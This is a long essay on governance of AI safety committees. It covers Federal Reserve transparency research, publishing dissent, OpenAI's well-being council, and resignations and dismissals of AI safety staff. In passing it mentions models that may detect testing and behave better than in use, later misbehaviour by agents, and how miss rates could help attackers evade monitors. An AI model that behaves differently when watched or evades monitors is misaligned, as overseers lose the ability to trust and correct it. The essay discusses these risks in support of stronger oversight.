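### What changed when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

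Much of the best evidence on the effects of publicity comes from an accident at the Federal Reserve. Staff had taped the rate-setting committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while politicians were pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that the staff had kept nearly verbatim transcripts.

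Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the bank agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years and later extended the policy to new ones. Until that autumn members had thought their discussions were private, and afterwards they spoke for the record. They had not asked for the change, so researchers can rule out that it happened because members already wanted to debate differently.

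Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that publication made members less willing to voice dissent. An earlier version of the study, a 2004 working paper, reports this effect for both interest rates and the "bias", the committee's signal about future policy. The finding concerns what members said in meetings, where a cautious member could previously have objected without casting a dissenting vote.

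Comparing the years before and after 1993 has a weakness, because the economy was changing too. If the right interest rate became easier to agree on, members would have disagreed less even in private. Hansen and colleagues therefore looked at whether newer members changed more than experienced ones at the same meetings. Outsiders know less about a newcomer, so her remarks affect her reputation more.

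"Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC" used software that sorts text into topics to study all 149 meetings of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee between August 1987 and January 2006. After the Fed began publishing transcripts, meetings became less interactive, more scripted and fuller of numbers. Compared with experienced colleagues, newer members began to use more figures and cover a wider range of topics in the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks. In the discussion of policy, which Greenspan opened by stating his own preference, newer members interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

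To judge which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues later discussed. Newer members became more influential after publication, especially over Greenspan. They conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

That is a reasonable reading for a committee that meets eight times a year and can correct its mistakes. But the measure tracks which topics colleagues took up, not whether the committee set better interest rates. The balance could also be worse for a safety committee. If the one person who suspects a faulty monitor keeps quiet, a better-prepared discussion of everything else won't make up for it.

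Committee members can also avoid publicity by arguing in private before the meeting, so that the transcript shows less disagreement than there was. Hansen and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. The Federal Reserve follows a policy, similar to the US law on open meetings, that rules out a private meeting of the whole committee. Greenspan did visit other governors in their offices beforehand to explain his leanings. But the results were stronger when the researchers looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, most of whom worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk privately. A seven-member committee within one AI company could easily meet in private beforehand.

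Hays's *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* reports that Kevin Warsh, who wrote a study of the Bank of England in 2014, has changes in mind for the Federal Reserve, and that Ellen Meade expects him to seek more open debate at its meetings.

### Why publicity increases both preparation and conformity

When outsiders can read what each member said, they can judge her ability. To protect her reputation, publicity can lead her both to bring more evidence and to avoid taking a position alone, in case she turns out to be the only one who was wrong. Hansen and colleagues quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve, who thought a young president with "a family to feed" would be more moderate in opposing the governors.

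Members may also want the committee to look united. Hansen and colleagues cite a model by Visser and Swank (2007) in which publicity makes committee members conform if they are unsure of their expertise. A united front can improve outsiders' opinion of each member. Suppose outsiders think that each of two advisers has a 50% chance of being good. Good advisers always read the evidence correctly, and poor ones are right half the time. If the two agree, outsiders should raise the chance that either of them is good to 60%. If they disagree, at least one must be poor, and the chance for each falls to 33%.

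A public disagreement makes even the good adviser look worse until events show who was right. Both advisers therefore have a reason to agree on one answer in private, and if the truth takes years to come out, a wrong answer will protect their reputations nearly as well as a right one. The effect would be weaker if customers expected experts to disagree, as investors expect central bankers to.

Publicity can also push members toward dissent. In other models that Hansen and colleagues describe, members who know their own ability take unexpected positions to look clever. A safety researcher might also object too often if researchers elsewhere admire dissent and she values their respect more than her employer's. But an employee whose seat comes up for renewal every year seems more likely to agree too much.

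Whether outsiders see the discussion or only the vote also matters. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes compare secrecy, full transparency and a milder form of transparency like the Federal Reserve's practice before 1993. Their model predicts that under secrecy or mild transparency, members pool what they know and vote for whatever the combined information supports. Under full transparency, each member votes according to her own initial information. Less able members do so even when the discussion has convinced them that they were wrong, because visibly changing their minds would suggest that they had been poorly informed. Hansen and colleagues cite Fehrler and Hughes's laboratory experiment as evidence of conformity.

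This kind of stubbornness can hurt the group when one member knows far more than the others, because the group would do better if the others let the expert persuade them.

These results suggest that a safety committee should publish votes and final reasons but keep its discussion private. A member would have to prepare, because her name or her argument would appear in public, but she could still raise a half-formed worry or change her mind in the meeting. The company shouldn't publish members' pre-meeting notes, since readers could compare them with the votes and see who had switched. Nobody has tested this arrangement at an AI developer, and the results come from committees that set interest rates, which is very different from making decisions about software monitors.

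### What an AI safety adviser can publish

When a safety adviser dissents, her strongest evidence is often something her company has good reason to keep secret, whereas a central banker who dissents can usually point to published inflation and employment figures.

Anthropic lists reasons for removing material from its public risk reports, including legal duties, trade secrets, personal privacy and the danger that someone could use it to cause harm. Under the same policy, outside reviewers may not disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A committee member who wanted to publish her dissent would face much the same limits.

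Within the limits, the three doubters could probably write that nobody has measured how often the monitors miss an attack, because an attacker would learn nothing from this about how to get past them. They should not describe an attack that works. It is less clear whether they could publish a miss rate. If the company published that the monitors miss one attack in 12, customers would know how far to trust the monitors, but an attacker would know to expect success after about a dozen attempts.

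The company will be tempted to redact embarrassing facts by calling them dangerous, so the executives who want to release the model shouldn't be the only ones editing an objection to it. In its risk reports, Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. It also asks outside reviewers whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the report. A company could treat a published dissent the same way, by marking each cut and having an outsider who has read the full text say whether the missing passages matter to the argument.

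Anthropic also promises that any non-disparagement agreement, which forbids people to criticise a company, will not stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, or stop anyone from revealing that the agreement exists. This protects a member who says that a release was a mistake, but it doesn't entitle her to publish confidential test results to prove it. Readers would then have to decide how much to trust her conclusion without seeing the evidence.

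An unsigned opinion gives less protection on a small committee of specialists. If only one of seven members knows the monitors well, a detailed page about their weaknesses would effectively identify her as the author. The committee could instead publish a tally for each reason, for example that five of seven members thought the tests were reliable but only four thought the safeguards were adequate. This would tell outsiders what the dispute was about without revealing any member's writing style or speciality.

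Delaying publication solves part of the secrecy problem, because a company can safely describe a weakness once it has repaired it or withdrawn the model. The central banks' delays would be too long, since five years is probably longer than a model's commercial life, and the ECB's older minutes come out only after 30 years. Tying publication to the repair would be better, with a fixed deadline so that the company can't postpone it forever.

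But late publication doesn't help a hospital deciding this month whether to buy the model. Delay also doesn't restore full candour, because members of the Federal Reserve's committee changed how they spoke even though nobody would read their words for five years. The company could publish the vote count and a short, safe statement of the reasons when it releases the model, and the rest later.

Outside reviewers could also pass on an insider's doubt. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its selection. Reviewers receive the risk report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. A reviewer who shares an employee's concern can therefore tell the public that the concern is sound without naming the employee or revealing the evidence.

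This works only if the reviewer hears about the worry. Anthropic doesn't mention its internal feedback among the material for reviewers, but it expects to spend some time answering their follow-up questions, so a reviewer could ask whether any staff disagreed.

The public might also wait more than five weeks after the report goes to the board and the Trust, because Anthropic shares it with reviewers within a week of that submission and then asks for their comments within 30 days. The company hopes to hold the whole review before the directors' own.

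Unless the Trust requests a review, Anthropic has to commission one only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information important to judging the risk. Employees who can read the unredacted report may object that the public version omits too much. An outvoted member could use that objection to bring in a reviewer, even if she can't publish anything herself.

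### OpenAI's well-being council and "adult mode"

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of outside experts to advise it on how its products affect users' emotions and mental health. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members, most of them academics. The council is advisory, since OpenAI stated in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it would "remain responsible for the decisions we make". According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, the council's advice also covers product, research and policy decisions.

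OpenAI was then planning an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. Council members had expressed strong reservations, but at a meeting in January 2026 the company told them it was going ahead. According to a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, the members were unanimous and furious. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children could find ways to access the adult mode. One member said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

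The Journal attributed its account to people familiar with the matter and did not name the member. Readers learned the gist of the advisers' concerns and that all of them opposed the plan, which a published tally would also have shown. They didn't get a full statement of reasons or the company's reply to each one. The most quotable remark was harder to check than the article's report that OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time, which could have let millions of children into erotic chats. A written minority opinion could have started with that figure and specified an acceptable error rate.

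Unanimity also gave the members some protection. Their names were public, but because they all objected, OpenAI couldn't single anyone out merely for opposing the plan. The three doubters on the committee of seven would not have that protection if someone told a reporter about a split vote. Most of the council's members also had jobs at universities or hospitals, so they depended less on OpenAI than its employees do.

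OpenAI postponed the launch before the Journal's article appeared in March, so the article can't have caused the delay. The council's private objections may have contributed, but the company said it was giving priority to other products, and the Journal's sources also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems.

OpenAI later put the plan on hold indefinitely. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback*, which follows a Financial Times report, attributes this to worries among employees and investors. It adds that the company had trouble training the model and was dropping side projects as it prepared for a possible public offering. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* mentions the council's opposition alongside these pressures.

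The bad publicity could have made investors more nervous about a product that some already expected to make little profit. It is just as possible that OpenAI would have dropped the plan without the publicity. The company says it now wants long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment before it decides, which comes close to answering the council's first warning.

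## Resigning over a decision

A committee member whose private and public objections have changed nothing can still resign. She can give up only her committee seat or leave her job as well, and she can choose whether to explain why.

### Leaving the seat or the company

If one of the three doubters gives up her seat but keeps her job, she no longer takes part in decisions she distrusts and can still talk to the people who build the monitors. But outsiders will struggle to tell her protest from an ordinary change of duties. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, quietly left that post and stayed at the company as an intern, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. He wrote that he was "back to building", which does not suggest a disagreement, but a member who left the same way in protest would look no different.

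OpenAI's one-year terms allow an even quieter exit. A member of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can decline reappointment, and because the company expects some rotation, nobody has to ask why. She avoids a quarrel, but the company doesn't benefit from what she knows. If she wants the directors to learn why she left, she should write to them, even if she says nothing publicly.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same month over one decision, the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT, and explained why in a newspaper article.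 She argued that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor" (Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but she feared that it would not keep those promises for long.

OpenAI can reply to Hitzig, and in a year or two anyone can check whether she was right. Sharma's letter gave Anthropic nothing specific to fix. He may have had good reasons for saying so little, including confidentiality, but safety advisers who resign over a release should try to write a letter like Hitzig's. They can repeat their recorded dissent, which already names the decision, their objection and the test that would have answered it, and leave out any dangerous details. They should first check whether they have signed a non-disparagement agreement.

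### Exit and voice

The usual names for the two basic responses to a failing organisation, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and complaining. A customer who switches brands uses exit, and a party member who argues at the annual conference uses voice. Hirschman argued that loyalty makes people put off leaving and try harder to change things first.

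The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone who could leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its best critics. Hirschman also saw that people who leave may still live with the consequences of the organisation's decisions. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people whom the public schools educated. Similarly, a safety adviser who resigns over a model that can break into software will still use hospitals and banks that the model could attack.

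In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff who object, and sometimes quit and speak up, have achieved a good deal with modest effort. This is partly because many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. If he is right, a threat to resign works best when the committee member would be hard to replace. A specialist in detecting cyberattacks would have more leverage than a generalist, and a member whom leadership would be glad to lose would have none.

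An executive may also regard the subject as none of the employees' business. When OpenAI staff raised concerns after the company took on Pentagon contracts, chief executive Sam Altman told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a New Yorker profile cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Members of a safety committee have more standing to object, because the company has asked for their opinion on releases, but they could still get the same answer if they objected to a customer rather than a model.

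Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation in July 2026, after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that, in his view, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Before he left, he rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative proposal, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Google replied that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner objected that these commitments don't bind the company.

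His proposal makes the resignation more informative. Outsiders can see that he had offered Google another way to proceed, so they have less reason to think that he simply disliked military work or had already decided to leave.

### How a resignation changes later votes

The most practical objection to resigning is that it removes a cautious vote. In the committee of seven, the three doubters lost by one vote. If one of the four in the majority opposes the next model, the doubters can stop it only if all three are still on the committee. If one of them has resigned and her seat is empty, the vote is tied. If the chief executive has filled the seat with someone who favours release, the model passes four to three.

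A simple calculation shows how quickly this effect grows. It assumes a committee of seven members who judge independently, with four votes enough for a release. Each of the four ordinary members votes to release an unsafe model 40% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. For each of the three cautious members, the figures are 10% and 60%. Leadership replaces anyone who resigns with an ordinary member.

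| Cautious members who resign | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| One | 13.4% | 1.7% |
| Two | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 29.0% | 0.3% |

When all three leave, the committee lets through nearly four times as many unsafe models. It also holds back fewer safe ones, so a company that cared only about avoiding delays would prefer that they leave. The figures are invented, and real members would share evidence and influence one another. But the direction of both changes doesn't depend on the exact numbers, as long as the replacements are less cautious than the people who left.

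Resigning from an advisory committee gives up less influence than resigning from one whose decisions are binding. If the chief executive has ignored every recommendation that wasn't unanimous, one fewer objection may change little. The committee still loses the departing member's knowledge, though, and she no longer sees new test results. A year later she may still be a respected critic, but she will be commenting on models she hasn't examined.

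### Lending a name to the process

An adviser who stays on a committee that ignores her advice can do harm. Customers may trust a release more because a well-known specialist sits on the committee that reviewed it, even if she voted against the release.

The same thing can happen inside the company. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it, which is particularly dangerous if the board can't do the job well. An engineer might skip a difficult test because she assumes the committee will catch any problem, while the committee has asked for that same test and failed to get it. In that case, everyone would be safer without the committee. Schuett and colleagues also mention "ethics washing", in which a company uses its ethical principles mainly for public relations.

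A member can check whether her dissent has any effect by going through her objections from the past year. If one of them led to a better monitor or a longer test, she is doing something useful even if she lost most of the votes. Changes that colleagues made before a vote because they expected her to object also count. If she finds no changes after several serious objections, her presence probably helps the company's reputation more than its safety.

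How much a dissenting member's name on the committee misleads people depends partly on what the company publishes. If it publishes the vote counts, she can stay with a clearer conscience, which gives a company that wants to keep its dissenters a good reason to publish them. If it publishes only that its safety committee reviewed the model, she may have to resign to correct the impression that she agreed.

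### The ethics boards of Axon and Google

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an outside board to advise it on AI and policing technology. In 2022 the company announced plans to develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools, without first consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, by Schuett and colleagues' count, and in June the board effectively ended after three years.

Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics advisory board resigned, too many for the dispute to be mistaken for a personal quarrel. Outsiders could also understand their complaint without technical knowledge. Axon had asked them for ethical advice but announced an armed drone for schools without consulting them, which made their role look pointless. If only one member had resigned over the announcement, it would probably have attracted less attention, and Axon could have filled the seat.

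Whatever effect they had on the drone plan, the resignations left Axon without a working ethics board. Late in 2022 the company announced a successor, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. Schuett and colleagues note that it comments on only some of Axon's products, with a focus on racial equity and ethics. An adviser who resigns hoping for a stronger committee may not get one, because the company designs the replacement.

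The three doubters could leave their committee without a quorum by resigning only if the quorum were higher than four. Even then, leadership could restore it by appointing somebody before the next vote, though the delay would at least give the doubters' letter time to reach the directors.

Google shut down its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, following strong resistance to some of its members and before it could have advised on much. An expert who has doubts about a new committee's membership or powers does better to settle them before she accepts a seat. If she declines, she hasn't lent the committee her name, and the company may still change the charter to get her.

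### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

The best-known people to leave AI companies over safety were employees who, as far as is publicly known, did not sit on a committee that decided on releases. Their resignations show how companies and the public respond to this kind of protest, but not what happens when such a committee loses a voting member.

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led the Superalignment team. The team sought ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing resources. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for the computing power it needed. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he criticised how the company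 had treated safety over a period of years. A voting rule would not have helped him much, because his dispute was over the company's priorities and budget.

OpenAI disbanded the team almost immediately after its two leaders left. More researchers then left, and in August Fortune (2024) named eight, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. No one can know whether the team would have survived if Leike had stayed. He thought it lacked the means to do its work, so he may have given up less by resigning than his title suggests.

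In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) argues that such departures "should themselves constitute alarm bells". He reasons that researchers who believed AI was deadly serious had given up perhaps the best place in the world to work on the problem, with the best models to study and a good position from which to raise the alarm. He writes that they would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to supporting safety work.

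The first part of this argument is convincing, because people seldom give up a job they think vital over a small disagreement. A resignation that involves sacrifice therefore deserves more attention than a complaint. But "the only reason" is too strong. A researcher may leave because she thinks she can do the work better somewhere else, and former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic after a disagreement of this kind. She may also be wrong about the company, a possibility Salib allows for but finds much less likely.

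Altman's explanation, in the New Yorker profile, was that "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. That may well be true, but it doesn't address Leike's complaint, which was about computing power. It does suggest why objecting internally failed, since it is hard to persuade someone who sees the problem differently.

### David Robinson and the safety reports

David Robinson's job at OpenAI was closer to the work of a safety committee. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that in three and a half years there he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. That framework sets the rules under which the SAG gives its advice. Robinson resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture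 Is Broken".

Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds the problems and then strengthens the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim, he argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. He pointed to the attack on Hugging Face in July and to later misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working but said that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care it needs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

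He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* explains that these have several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake doesn't lead to disaster. He also doubted the tests, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

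Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson on the two changes he considered urgent. AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields. They also need new science to ensure that models make safe choices "when we aren't looking" before they build significantly more capable systems. A safety committee member could not get either change by winning a vote on one release. Robinson also said that the incentives for more safety would have to come from outside the companies, which would be a good reason for someone who held his views to leave.

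The timing supports this reading. His essay appeared on 3 October, five days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. That decision might have persuaded him to stay if he had been objecting to a particular release, but his complaint was about how the company worked, and one cautious decision didn't resolve it.

Robinson's case is also hard to reconcile with a rule that an ignored adviser should always leave or always stay. The public learned about OpenAI's models from the reports he oversaw, and if he had resigned after the second launch, the next ten might have been less informative. But each report also made the company look careful, and he came to believe it wasn't careful enough.

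He admitted that his announcement had become "something of a cliché", and that he was joining a "parade" of former colleagues. He had also hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. It is hardly surprising that one person about to criticise a large company would want professional help, though critics may hold it against him. The more serious problem is that after enough similar resignations, readers may stop paying attention to each one. People who have something specific to report will need to say it early in their letters.

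OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and it had done so in the preceding two months. The reply addressed some of Robinson's worries about safeguards, but OpenAI didn't promise the slower planning he had asked for or present any of these measures as a response to his leaving.

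### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

The resignation with the greatest public effect seems to have been that of Jacob Coxon, who did not work on safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In early September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

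*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post, and that the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. His post wasn't the only cause, because the Hugging Face attack had already made the subject news and the chief executives had their own reasons for speaking out. But other researchers had left with similar warnings before, to less effect.

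One difference was that key staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). This made it hard to dismiss the warning as the grievance of a man who had left after a few months, and those who agreed with him could still argue the point internally. One of the three doubters could likewise resign and give her reasons, while the other two keep their votes and confirm, as far as confidentiality allows, that she has described the disagreement fairly.

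### What leaving costs when the company is worth a trillion dollars

Coxon left Anthropic before he acquired his shares. The company's shares first traded publicly on 19 November 2026, and it ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion. Most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), an AFP report carried by Boursorama. Coxon spent the day speaking to protesters outside the company's offices.

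A person who gives up that much money is easier to believe. However, he still had shares in OpenAI, which plans to list in 2027. At Stanford University in November he called them "blood money" but hesitated to part with them, and people mocked him online. A few days later he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations. The promise did not make his arguments any better, but many people judge a warning partly by what the speaker stands to gain.

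Unvested shares also make the number of resignations a poor measure of disagreement. An adviser whose shares vest in six months has a strong reason to wait, and she may convince herself that she is staying to keep her vote. A company could reduce this pressure by letting safety committee members who resign over a recorded dissent keep the shares they would have received that year. The cost would be small for a company of this size, and outsiders would find it easier to believe that the members who stayed had done so freely.

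Now that Anthropic is public, its investors also have reason to care who leaves and why. NDTV reports that the company devoted 94 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to warnings, including one that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Investors can do little with such a general warning. If a director resigned because the company had released a particular model against her advice, investors would know which model to ask about.

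### When a dissenter should resign

A company or committee could require outvoted members to resign, leave the choice to them, or expect them to stay unless the company crosses a line they have set in advance.

Under the cabinet convention, a minister who can't support the government's policy is supposed to resign. This is close to the strict rule that members resign whenever they are outvoted, which would work badly on a safety committee. If a committee made one decision a month, a member who was outvoted on one in ten would have only a 28% chance of lasting a year. The members who lasted longest would be those who most often agreed with the majority, and anyone who wanted to keep her seat would learn to vote yes.

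Compulsory resignations would also give outsiders little information. If one lost vote in five concerns a grave danger and every outvoted member has to leave, an outsider who hears of a resignation can infer only a 20% chance of grave danger. If members can choose, and they resign in 60% of the grave cases and 5% of the others, the chance that a resignation concerns a grave danger is 75%.

Leaving the choice to the member is therefore much better, but she has to decide just after losing an argument, with her colleagues asking her to stay and perhaps a great deal of money at stake. She can always find a reason to wait for one more release. She might equally resign in anger over something she would have accepted a month later.

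Under the third rule, she decides beforehand what would make her leave. She might decide to resign if the company releases a model that failed a test the company had called essential, or if it tells the public that the committee was unanimous when it wasn't. Axon's members could have written down that they would resign if the company announced a weapon without consulting them. Such events are easy to recognise, and she is less likely to change her conditions if she has already shown them to somebody else.

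Resignation lines based on single events would not have covered most of what troubled Leike and Robinson, whose complaints built up over many months. A member can allow for this by adding a cumulative line, such as three serious dissents in a year that nobody with power to change the decision has answered. She can also set a date, perhaps when her term comes up for renewal, to review the year's objections and decide whether to continue.

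A committee member who has decided what would make her resign then has to choose whom to tell. If the chief executive knows exactly which decisions would make her resign, he can stop just short of them, or make one on purpose to get rid of her. If nobody knows, the prospect of her resignation can't deter anyone. The chair of the board's safety committee seems the best person to tell, since directors can act on the warning and have less reason to want her gone.

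The doubters should also talk to one another. Each may be willing to resign with the others but not alone, because leaving alone would make the remaining doubters more likely to lose the next vote. If they think a single release is a mistake but not a disaster, they should probably all stay, record their dissent and follow the monitoring results. If the company misreports their votes or stops showing them the evidence, their votes no longer protect anyone, and it makes more sense for the three to leave together and publish a joint letter.

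## Removal, dismissal and legal protection of dissenting members

If a dissenter decides to stay, the company can still take away her committee seat, her team or her job, even if it has no rule against dissent, and it seldom has to say why.

### Quiet ways to remove a member

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) serve one-year terms, so the company's leadership can remove dissenting members by letting their terms expire. If it reappointed 90% of the members who supported its plans and 60% of those who opposed them each year, 73% of the supporters would still have their seats after three rounds, but only 22% of the opponents. A committee with four supporters and three opponents would typically lose one or two members in the first year, which would look like ordinary rotation. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has ever dropped a member for dissenting, though under its rules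 such a decision would leave little evidence.

A company can also reorganise its safety teams. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that much shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate, and that the change would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. He may be right, since safety staff who work alongside the model's builders learn about problems sooner. But they now also depend on an executive who is responsible for research as well as safety. Nothing suggests that OpenAI aimed this change at dissenters, though a company that did want to weaken them could give the same reasons.

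Closing a group has a similar effect. *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt* (Fung, 2024) reports that when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, a spokesperson said spreading the staff across the company would help it achieve the team's goals. Even if it does, people dispersed in this way no longer have a vote as members of the group or a joint recommendation to object to.

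An employee who is dismissed from the company also loses her seat on the committee and usually forfeits any unvested shares. An outside director is safer from management, because a chief executive who wants to remove her has to persuade those with the power to do it, usually the other directors or the shareholders.

Members can also have this protection with short terms. Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), as the company described it in 2023, served one-year terms like members of the SAG, but they elected their own successors. A trustee who displeased the chief executive could therefore keep her seat if her fellow trustees still wanted her.

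### The OpenAI board conflict of November 2023

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, was a director of OpenAI's nonprofit when she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 on how governments and companies signal their intentions. The paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot while the release of ChatGPT set off a rush among competitors. According to The New York Times, Sam Altman complained to her that the paper could harm the company while federal regulators were investigating it. She defended it as academic work.

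Altman then reportedly tried to have Toner removed from the board. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he allegedly led one director to believe, falsely, that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, reportedly listed 20 occasions when he believed Altman had misled executives.

On 17 November, four of the six directors, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, voted to dismiss Altman. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave almost no details. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire those who left. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo kept his board seat.

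The two sides still disagree about what happened. In a 2024 article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley wrote that Altman had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that Altman had been clumsy in trying to get a director removed but had not tried to manipulate the board. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board to review the events attributed them to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". However, Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

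If the reports are right, Toner's board seat protected her at first. Altman needed other directors to turn against her, and his alleged attempt to persuade them became one of their complaints about him. On a committee like the SAG, he could have let her term expire without consulting anyone. She eventually lost her seat because of the staff and Microsoft, neither of whom had a vote on the board. The staff could leave together and Microsoft was ready to employ them, which would have left the directors with little to oversee.

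The directors' silence also hurt them, because they were asking hundreds of employees to accept the dismissal of a popular chief executive without an explanation. A written record of specific objections, with dates and his replies, would have given them something to show the staff, though it might not have changed the outcome.

In May 2024 OpenAI created a board committee on safety, with Altman as one of its leaders. Its five technical members had all supported him when the board removed him, either by resigning or by signing a letter threatening to resign. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, doubted that the other members would have "anywhere close to an equal voice", according to Observer's *Inside OpenAI’s 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024). Her worry about a committee led by the chief executive was reasonable. But the technical members' support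 for Altman is weak evidence that anyone chose them for their loyalty, because 95% of the staff backed the letter. Five employees chosen at random would all have been signatories 77% of the time. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, which became the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of outside directors.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Their case shows what can happen to outspoken safety staff, but none of them is known to have sat on the SAG, so it does not show how the company treats an outvoted committee member.

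All three had recently disagreed with the company or with the pace of the industry. Wang signed a letter from more than a thousand employees of AI companies who wanted to slow development. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In August 2026 Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. He says he discussed the proposal with a director and a senior executive. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he argued internally that METR would get too little access.

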